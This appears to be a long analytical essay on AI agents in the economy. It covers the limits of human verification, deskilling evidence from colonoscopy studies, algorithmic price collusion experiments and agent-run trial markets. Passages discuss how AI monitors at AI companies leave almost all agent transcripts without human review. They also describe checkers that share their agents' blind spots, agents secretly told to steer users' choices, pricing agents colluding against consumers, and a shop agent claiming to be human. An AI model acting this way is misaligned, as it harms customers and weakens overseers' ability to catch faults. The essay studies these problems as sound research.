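| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 30 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 20 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 20 |

Cheaper computing moves tasks from the two lower zones into the two upper ones. As people lose experience, checking becomes more expensive, which moves tasks from the safe zone into the risky one.

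Nothing in the model forces a firm to leave risky tasks to people. Suppose a firm saves $10 on each contract an agent makes instead of an employee. One contract in 200 is faulty and does $2,400 of damage, an average of $12 a contract. The firm pays a tenth of the damage, and customers and suppliers bear the rest. If the firm skips a $6 review, it gains $8.80 a contract while others lose $10.80. If it pays for the review, which catches every fault, it gains only $4 and nobody is harmed. A profit-seeking firm will skip the review, although society would be $6 a contract better off with it. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would lose $2 a contract without the review, so it would pay for the review.

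Catalini and colleagues reach the same result in general form. As the share of the damage a firm must pay for approaches zero, its verification budget shrinks to the minimum. They add that one firm's checking produces tools and precedents that other firms can use for free, so even a careful firm checks less than would be best for everyone.

### A million contracts and a hundred reviewers

Suppose agents make 1,000,000 contracts a day and each takes six minutes to review. A hundred reviewers working eight hours a day could check 8,000 contracts, or 0.8% of the total. Checking them all would take 12,500 reviewers and cost $6 million a day at $60 an hour.

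Whether 0.8% is alarming depends partly on how the firm picks the contracts. Say 5,000 of the million are faulty. If the reviewers take a random sample, they will find about 40 faults and can estimate that between 0.35% and 0.65% of all contracts are faulty. The precision of this estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total, so the same hundred people could do nearly as well with a billion contracts. But they stop only the faults they find, and the other 4,960 faulty contracts take effect. The model's formula for the harm that leaks into the economy gives the same number:

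X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of work agents do, and τ measures how closely that work matches what people want. If we take s_v to be the share of contracts reviewed, then X_A is 4,960 when τ is 0.995 and L_a is one million.

Sampling works badly for rare disasters. If ten of the million contracts could ruin the firm, a day's sample has less than an 8% chance of including any of them, and on average about 13 days would pass before a reviewer saw one.

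Six minutes is enough to review a contract only if its faults are visible on the page. Some faults appear later. If a contract turns out to be bad when a supplier fails to deliver after 90 days, the agents will have made 90 million contracts before the first results come in. Reviewers can still read 0.8% of them, but they learn only whether the contracts look right. Hiring 12,400 more reviewers wouldn't reveal the delayed faults any sooner.

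Automated checks can help greatly. Suppose a program flags the 8,000 most suspicious contracts each day, including 4,000 of the 5,000 faulty ones. The same reviewers now stop a hundred times as many faults as they did with a random sample. But reviewers who read only flagged contracts will never see the 1,000 faults the program misses. If the firm used 1,000 of its daily reviews for a random sample of the contracts the program passed, reviewers would find about one missed fault a day. Within a few weeks they would know that the program had a blind spot and could start to work out what it was. A small number of human reviews can therefore test a much larger number of automated checks, as long as people keep doing them.

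### Too little time to look

Catalini and colleagues write that "the binding constraint is not comprehension but verification bandwidth". In their view, people can use an agent safely without knowing how it works, as long as they can check what it produces. But a manager who can judge the work of one agent may not have time to judge the work of a hundred.

Some results are much easier to check than to find. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) mention in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. They estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through everything the agents wrote. A computer verified the solution, so nobody has to read it all.

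The model is therefore less directly about understanding than it may seem. It describes an economy with local understanding available, in that somebody could explain almost any given contract, but nobody has looked at most of them. Even checking every contract wouldn't produce system-level understanding. In the water-filter price spiral, a reviewer would have approved every price. The formulas assign a cost and a delay to each task separately, so they leave out faults that arise only from the way tasks interact. But a firm that checks a random 0.8% of its contracts may still know its own agents quite well.

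The model represents people's ability to understand the work only through S, the reviewers' experience. If S declines, people lose some of that ability as well as time.

### How experience runs down

Catalini and colleagues call the first cause of decline the "missing junior loop". Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and firms automate the junior work first. In the simple version, experience changes at the rate

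dS/dt = T_m + T_sim − d × S

People's experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d, where gains and losses balance. Here T_m is the share of their time that people spend doing measurable work themselves, T_sim is the share they spend practising on simulated cases, and d is the fraction of their experience they lose each year.

Suppose people spend half their time on such work, don't practise otherwise, and lose a tenth of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 5. If automation cuts the work to a tenth of their time, experience will eventually fall to 1, and every check will cost five times as much. But the fall is slow. Experience is still about 3.4 after five years, and half the decline takes about seven. A firm could stop training juniors and notice little for some time, because the people it had already trained would still be there.

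The second cause is the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an agent's work, the company can record the correction and train the next agent on it. Experts would do better as a group if they withheld what they know, but one who refuses gains little, since another expert will sell much the same knowledge. The corrections lower the cost of automating the task, so firms give people less of that work, and their experience declines through the first equation. Recorded corrections can also lower the cost of checking, as Catalini and colleagues accept elsewhere, because an archive of audited cases helps a reviewer judge new work quickly. The curse is therefore one of several effects of recording corrections, and the simple version of the model leaves it out.

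Wages cause a more technical difficulty. In the simple version the wage is fixed, so losing experience makes checking more expensive. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let an expert's wage rise faster than her experience. If twice the experience earns 2.8 times the wage, for example, a check by the better expert costs 40% more. Taken literally, this implies that losing experience makes checking cheaper, the opposite of the main result. The two versions are consistent only if wages also rise when experts become scarce. That is plausible, and Catalini and colleagues mention it, but they don't solve for wages.

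A study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. It has been cited as evidence of the "missing junior loop", in which firms hire fewer junior workers and so train fewer future reviewers. The decline suggests that firms are offering fewer junior jobs, but it can't show that they will later have worse reviewers.

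### Skill loss among endoscopists

Medicine offers a more direct test of whether people lose skill when they delegate. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of Polish endoscopists who had started to use such software. They compared colonoscopies performed without the software before its introduction with those performed without it afterwards. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures, and the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

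The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points (HMP Global Learning Network), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. In an analysis that also included the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes during the same period, such as in the mix of patients. Sánchez, who reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning, classes the finding as a "signal" rather than as demonstrated. His search found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

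A trial published a few months before his review points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It measured the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

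| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection held steady, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal.

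The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. They had also gained more than a year of practice since the start, which could have hidden some decline. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with the three-year study.

Whether the loss is temporary or lasting matters a great deal for the model, because experience in its equation declines over years and takes years to rebuild. A decline that disappears once the doctor stops using AI looks more like inattention, and a firm could cure it by having staff do some of the work unaided. It would still be dangerous in an emergency, when people have to take over at once. The main risk in the model is that some people never do the work at all. None of these studies tests the missing junior loop, because all the endoscopists kept performing colonoscopies,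 and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 before the trial.

### Who reviews the agents at AI companies

Catalini and colleagues also predict that firms will use AI to check AI, because AI checking gets cheaper as computing does. Anthropic, one of the companies that make the most advanced models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues call this process "Handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Most of their evidence comes from the companies' own reports.

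On the internal platform Anthropic's staff use most, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' sessions a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people review about 50 of them. These figures imply that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people review at most one in a million. Even the hundred reviewers in the illustration, who already seem too few, check 8,000 in a million. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the agents' coding sessions received further review.

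Review has passed to AI systems at these companies, but the percentages understate human oversight. They cover dedicated safety reviews and leave out the staff who direct agents and approve their output in their ordinary work. People also make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. However, one company has admitted that its "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". This is a loss of local understanding at a firm that employs many of the people best able to understand the code.

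People can also be slow to act. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues also imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

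AI companies have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Anthropic reports that its agents' sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would finish five times as fast. Catalini and colleagues describe the same pressure, but it is probably stronger at AI companies than at most firms because they know the technology best, race one another, and may trust their own products.

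### Whether checking has to fall behind

The model's pessimistic conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that human checking doesn't scale. This is partly true by definition. Once software can do part of a check, such as running a standard test on a piece of code, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that part from verification to ordinary automated work, so only the part that needs a person still counts as verification. But in the contract example, the program that picked out suspicious contracts made each reviewer a hundred times as effective, which would ordinarily count as scaling.

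They do allow for "augmentation", in which software helps people check more, and breast screening shows that it can work. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, about 106,000 women had their scans read either by two radiologists, the standard method, or with the help of AI. The AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women. At that rate, the same radiologists could read about 1.8 times as many scans. That is a large gain for a hospital, but human checking would still fall behind if agents' output grew a thousandfold. Audit trails can also help people find faults sooner.

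In the model, only verified work adds to useful output, so unchecked work is also assumed to be worthless. But in the example, 987,040 of the unreviewed contracts are good, and the firm and its customers benefit from them whether or not anyone has read them. Leaving them out understates the useful output of an economy with little checking. Good contracts do lose some value if buyers can't tell them from bad ones, but they don't lose all of it.

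The other doubtful assumption is that AI checkers share the blind spots of the agents they check. Suppose a checker misses a tenth of the 5,000 faulty contracts, leaving 500. A second checker that independently misses a tenth would leave only 50, but a copy of the first would miss the same 500. Catalini and colleagues represent this danger by a factor that sets how much faster agents drift away from people's wishes under AI checking than under human checking. They assume that this factor is large and don't estimate it.

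Checkers built on the same model, or trained on the same data, probably make some of the same mistakes, and Pistillo and colleagues share this worry about the monitors at AI companies. But a firm can choose a checker from a different developer, or a simple program that compares each price with a limit. Humans would never have read most of the million contracts, so without an AI check those would go unchecked. A flawed checker is better than none unless it reassures people so much that they stop looking or hand over more than they otherwise would. Christiano's argument about easily measured goals shows why that reassurance is a real danger, since agents that learn to satisfy the checker will appear to improve.

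Human reviewers' judgments may not be independent of the software they check. Sánchez describes studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system gave them a wrong suggestion, and doctors trained in AI literacy were misled too. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. A company could measure the problem by planting faults in agents' work and counting how many its reviewers catch. Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

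## Laboratory experiments with pricing algorithms

Checking tasks one at a time can miss faults that arise only when programs interact. Economists have closely studied one such fault, algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without a human agreement to do so. Laboratory experiments are a good way to study how well people can understand this collusion, because researchers control every program in the market and can rerun any moment with something changed.

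### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two sellers of similar products. Each unit costs 1 to supply. In every period, the sellers simultaneously each choose one of 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Economists use a price of about 1.47 as the competitive benchmark, because at that price neither seller could earn more that period by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

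Each seller uses Q-learning, the simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps its estimates in a table, with a row for every situation and a column for every price. A situation is just the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, called Q, of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

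new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much weight new experience gets. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so a profit in the next period is worth 95% of the same profit now. Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the program earns 0.30, and the best estimate in the situation it reaches is 6.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

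The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate. After 100,000 periods it still chooses at random 67% of the time, and after a million less than 2% of the time. It is given no information about customers, rivals or collusion. A session ends when both programs' preferred prices have stayed the same in every situation for 100,000 periods.

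To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used an index called the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In this market each seller earns 0.2229 per period at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. Over 1,000 sessions the average profit gain was 0.849, which means the programs earned about 0.3202 per period and captured about 85% of the extra profit available at the monopoly price. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

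### The forced price cut

A program can also keep charging a high price because it has never learned that a lower one would be more profitable. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts them.

Calvano and colleagues found some evidence of strategy by changing the programs. When they removed the memory of past prices, so that a program couldn't react to its rival, the profit gain was small. The gain also fell to 16% when they lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, which makes future punishment matter much less.

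In their main test, they waited until two programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The program that had been forced to cut also charged a low price when it regained control of its pricing. Both then raised their prices again, and in most cases the episode was over within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and more than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

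After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues thought this would be natural if one program was punishing the other, but hard to explain if both were just drifting back to a resting point. They also calculated that, at the prices the programs actually charged, each lost an average of 0.2% by not responding perfectly to its rival. They concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit a trained program.

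### A punishment that doesn't deter

That conclusion now looks too strong. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and got the same pattern after a forced price cut. They then switched off learning and forced one program in each pair to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the pairs the rival cut its price, and prices recovered much as they had after the forced cut. Punishing a rival for raising its price would make little sense for a cartel, so the similar response to a price cut may not be punishment either.

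With learning off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one pair in the next period, so researchers can trace what follows from all 225 possible price pairs. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point eventually led to the same prices or the same short cycle of prices. These programs would have returned to their high prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found almost the same thing, in 92% of their sessions, and had taken it to mean that the programs were good at restarting cooperation.

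Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may legitimately react to every departure from the usual prices. Their stronger evidence is about whether cheating is profitable. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in 2020. But a program can cheat more effectively than by cutting its price for one period and then returning to its earlier behavior. They calculated the best possible plan against each program, which anticipates the rival's reactions and keeps adjusting to them, and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that they trained until the programs settled, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain was still 10.4%.

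On their reading, the 0.2% figure measured only the gain from changing a single move and then carrying on as before, so both figures can be right. The programs never find the better plan because they have almost stopped experimenting by the time prices settle. In related work that the audit reviews, Asker and colleagues found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also learned what the prices they hadn't chosen would have earned.

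A real competitor might not find the better plan either, since calculating it requires the rival's whole table. The audit is therefore no reason to expect prices to fall soon. But it undermines the claim that a threat keeps them high, at least for this simple kind of program.

The high prices also depend more on which programs are paired than on either program alone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with others from different sessions and measured prices on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. The average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired programs and let them keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then climbed again in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

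### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models are already trained, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, an agent received both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself, but not the demand formula or the fact that its rival was a program. It wrote out its reasoning and plans, then set a price. Each run lasted 300 periods.

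All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt added that they "should not take actions which undermine profitability". Another included the statement that a seller that undercuts its competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion, but each led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs. The version that stressed profitability produced much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's. With the version that mentioned sales, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain works out at about 0.55.

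The second prompt contained a fact about customers that wasn't in the first, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. Fish and colleagues gave each prompt to fresh agents and asked whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and all 20 answers in each group were yes.

Fish and colleagues got a result that would have been even harder to foresee when they changed the sales prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, although impatient sellers should find it harder to collude because they care more about the immediate gain from undercutting. The agents' plans also became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents pay more attention to it.

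A merchant could write any of these prompts in good faith. She might also ask the model whether it would lead her to collude with other sellers. When the researchers asked GPT-4 this, the answer was no.

They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that stressed profitability. The average profit gain was about 0.43, lower than GPT-4's with the same prompt but still well above zero.

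### What the agents' written reasoning revealed

Fish and colleagues split the plans in the agents' notes into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By an automatic measure of meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one. The prompt that led to higher prices also produced more of these sentences.

This didn't establish that worry about price wars caused the high prices, since a model can write one thing and act on another. To test whether it did, the researchers went back to 1,008 moments in the original runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again, trying three different sentences at each moment. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038.

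The agents did act on what the sentences meant. The researchers also erased the agents' other notes, which could have affected prices, but they did this the same way in both experiments, so the erasure can't easily explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

The written plans were still a poor guide to why the agents priced as they did. Fewer than three in a thousand of their sentences mentioned price wars. The inserted warning raised prices by 0.058 under the prompt that mentioned sales but by only 0.020 under the one that stressed profitability. Fish and colleagues infer that agents with the profitability prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even though they seldom wrote about it. The researchers could not tell what in the model's training had created this inclination.

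### Collusion among simulated traders

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which speculators know what an asset is worth. A speculator who trades heavily on this knowledge pushes the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for all of them. They can collude by all trading cautiously, so that each earns more. The simulated market also includes a market maker who sets the price, investors who respond only to the price, and "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

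The speculators used Q-learning with a memory of one period. In a wide range of conditions, they earned more than they would have under competition, and the market became less liquid and its prices less informative. Dou and colleagues identify two causes.

When there was little noise and prices tracked the asset's value only loosely, the programs learned something like a threat. If the price moved far from what cautious trading would produce, they traded aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. When there was a lot of noise, a speculator couldn't tell a cheating rival from a random burst of orders. Dou and colleagues prove that such a threat then can't sustain collusion, even among perfectly rational traders. The programs still made excess profits because of a bias in how they learned.

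An example, which is not from the paper, shows how the bias works. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns 30 or loses 10 with equal probability, for an average of 10, while a cautious one always earns 8. A program starts with the correct estimates and a learning rate of one half, and considers only immediate profit. If the aggressive strategy loses on the first attempt, its estimate falls from 10 to 0. The program then switches to the cautious strategy and, unless it experiments again, never corrects the estimate. If the first attempt succeeds, the estimate rises to 20 and the program keeps using the aggressive strategy, but a loss on the second attempt lowers the estimate to 5 and the program switches then. The program corrects an overestimate by continuing to use the strategy, but it may never retry a strategy it underestimates. When all the speculators make this mistake, they all become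 cautious and earn more as a result.

Dou and colleagues call collusion sustained by threats "artificial intelligence" and collusion caused by a learning bias "artificial stupidity". High profits alone don't distinguish the two, but they respond differently to changes in the market. Less noise strengthened collusion based on threats and weakened collusion caused by the bias. Changing how much the programs valued future profits affected threat-based collusion much more. Given the audit of pricing programs, a reaction that looks like a threat is weak evidence of one, but these differences give some independent support for the distinction.

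Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This complaint about the word is fair and matters for the law, but the investors on the other side of the trades lose money whatever the behavior is called.

### Would real firms get the same results?

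The most obvious difficulty is time, since Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle with one typical choice of settings. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that prices in the German petrol market change about once an hour. At that rate, a million periods would take 114 years. Experimenting is also expensive, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that in many industries the losses would bankrupt the firm or get its managers fired before the programs settled.

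Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train programs in a simulation before using them. The second reply is weak because trained programs did badly against programs they had not trained with. Faster learning is a better answer. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced algorithms can reach collusive prices much sooner in the same market, though only in some runs. Language models reach them within 300 periods. The objection that learning is too slow is therefore strong against Q-learning in shops but has little force against language-model agents. Firms may hardly use Q-learning, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

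Most experiments also pair a program with a copy of itself, although real sellers have different software, data and aims. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested these differences with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights are public. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

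| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

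Most kinds of differences between the pricing algorithms reduced prices a good deal. A difference in model size didn't, because the larger model set a high price first and the smaller one followed. Using varied software therefore doesn't guarantee competition, and a regulator would have to know which differences matter.

The results for patience also seem to conflict with those of Fish and colleagues, whose agents ignored an instruction to prefer early profits. The difference could be due to the models or to the wording of the instructions, since Keppo and colleagues specified a time horizon while Fish and colleagues stated a general preference. Someone who knew only one of these experiments would probably have predicted the other's result wrongly.

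Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm with the same settings. They argue that real speculators might also stick to similar, fairly basic algorithms, because adopting a better one would start a race that left everybody with small profits. This is unconvincing, because the first firm to upgrade would gain before its rivals caught up and would have no obvious reason to hold back. Their other argument, that many firms build on the same underlying models, is more plausible.

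The last worry is that researchers may have found collusion by choosing settings that favor it. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, and the profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. The gain was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, though it fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random. Other choices matter more, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes work in which programs that experimented enough didn't collude at all.

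Studies have reported different effects from increasing the number of permitted prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number from 15 to 100, the average price fell from 64% to 24% of the way between competition and monopoly. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. These results may not conflict, because one measures price and the other profit, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million periods whether or not the programs had settled. But a firm that chose the number of prices for convenience could unknowingly affect whether its program colludes.

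### Full access to the code was not enough

Calvano and colleagues could look up what each program would do in every possible situation, which nobody studying human sellers has ever been able to do. They still found the strategies hard to describe, because programs reacted differently from session to session. Averaging the programs' reactions to other prices revealed no recognisable pattern, even among programs that had settled on the same prices.

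The researchers could therefore predict a trained program's next price exactly and, with a log, reconstruct every step of its training, but they couldn't tell from the table why prices stayed high. To find out, they had to intervene by forcing a price cut or removing a program's memory. Later researchers forced price rises, swapped partners and inserted sentences into an agent's notes. Although each program in the original experiment has only a few thousand numbers, economists still disagree six years later about what its best-known result means. They disagree partly about the definition of collusion, but also about the size of the gain from cheating, a factual question whose answer was in the code from the start.

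People understood the programs better because they kept experimenting on them. A session in Calvano and colleagues' experiment takes a few seconds of computing time, and the later tests answered questions that the first had left open. These results therefore aren't evidence that such markets are beyond human understanding.

An investigator of a real market has fewer options. She has a record of the prices sellers charged, but it contains little about how their programs would react to prices they seldom see. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulated copy of the market. That would help, but the experiments that swapped partners suggest that one firm's program might behave competitively on its own, so she would also need the rival's program as it was at the time.

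Keppo and colleagues argue that authorities don't need to know why algorithms set high prices, because consumers are harmed whatever the cause and the law already deals with executives without knowing their thoughts. This works for detecting harm, since anyone who knows the competitive price can see that prices are above it. Choosing a remedy is harder because the same measure can have opposite effects depending on the cause. In Dou and colleagues' market, adding noise would weaken collusion that depends on threats but strengthen collusion that comes from the learning bias. A regulator who saw only the profits could pick the wrong explanation and make the problem worse.

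## Trial markets run by language-model agents

In the pricing experiments, each agent made one kind of decision and researchers controlled everything else. Since 2025, companies have also let language-model agents search for sellers, haggle, order stock and hire staff, sometimes with real money. These trials are less controlled but more closely resemble the economy in the scenarios, and the people who ran them could usually read the agents' messages to one another.

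### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which up to 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for restaurants or contractors. The customers and the money were imaginary. Each customer wanted one to three items, plus one or two features such as outdoor seating. The buying agent searched a directory, questioned sellers in ordinary language, received offers and paid for one. An order was worth twice the items' average price if it included everything the customer wanted, and nothing otherwise. If the items cost $11 on average, a complete order was worth $22, so a customer who paid $10 gained $12 if the order was complete and lost $10 if it was not.

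Buying agents run by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains for customers when the researchers gave them the three best matches. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut those gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents hardly compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and they seldom accepted the third. A seller in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by cooking better or charging less. Nobody designed the market to work this way, and the pattern is visible only across many purchases, since the customer in any one of them may well have got an acceptable meal at an acceptable price.

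The bias may also help explain why longer lists did harm. The researchers suggest that agents with a long list start more conversations with unsuitable sellers, whose poor offers may then arrive first. But they also found that most models contacted only a few sellers however long the list was, which fits badly with this explanation. Their other guess is that long lists confuse some models. Their only suggestion about the bias itself is that language models may have trouble with choices that unfold over time.

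A market operator might be able to reduce the bias without knowing its cause, for instance by holding offers and delivering them together. The stronger models showed little preference for the seller listed first in search results, so they might also treat offers more evenly when they arrive together.

### A shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small, real shop that the company ran with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius managed the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent.

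In the second phase, newer models ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, and a colleague that made branded merchandise. The sums were small. Seymour Cash congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and set a target of $15,000 for the quarter.

Weeks with a loss became rare, but it is hard to say why. Anthropic had upgraded the model, rewritten its instructions and given it better tools. It had also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes. Meanwhile, the employees who had enjoyed tricking Claudius were getting bored with it.

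The manager, Cash, probably helped little. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item. Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. This is direct but small-scale evidence for Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI checkers share the faults of the agents they check.

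Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anybody could read the messages, which were in English, but they had no discernible business purpose. Firmer instructions eventually stopped these chats. Anthropic was also "not entirely sure why" the shop sold its own branded hats so cheaply. Hardly anyone was better placed to find out, since the company had trained the model and run the shop, though the question may not have been worth investigating.

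### Unequal agents, contented customers

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a market in used goods for 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent with a $100 budget then traded for each employee without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees exchanged the actual goods afterwards.

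Anthropic ran the market four times and used the results of only one run for the actual exchange of goods. In two runs, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

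People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred the Opus results. Tossing 28 coins would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference, but these participants couldn't tell reliably. They could also compare their results from all four runs, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one.

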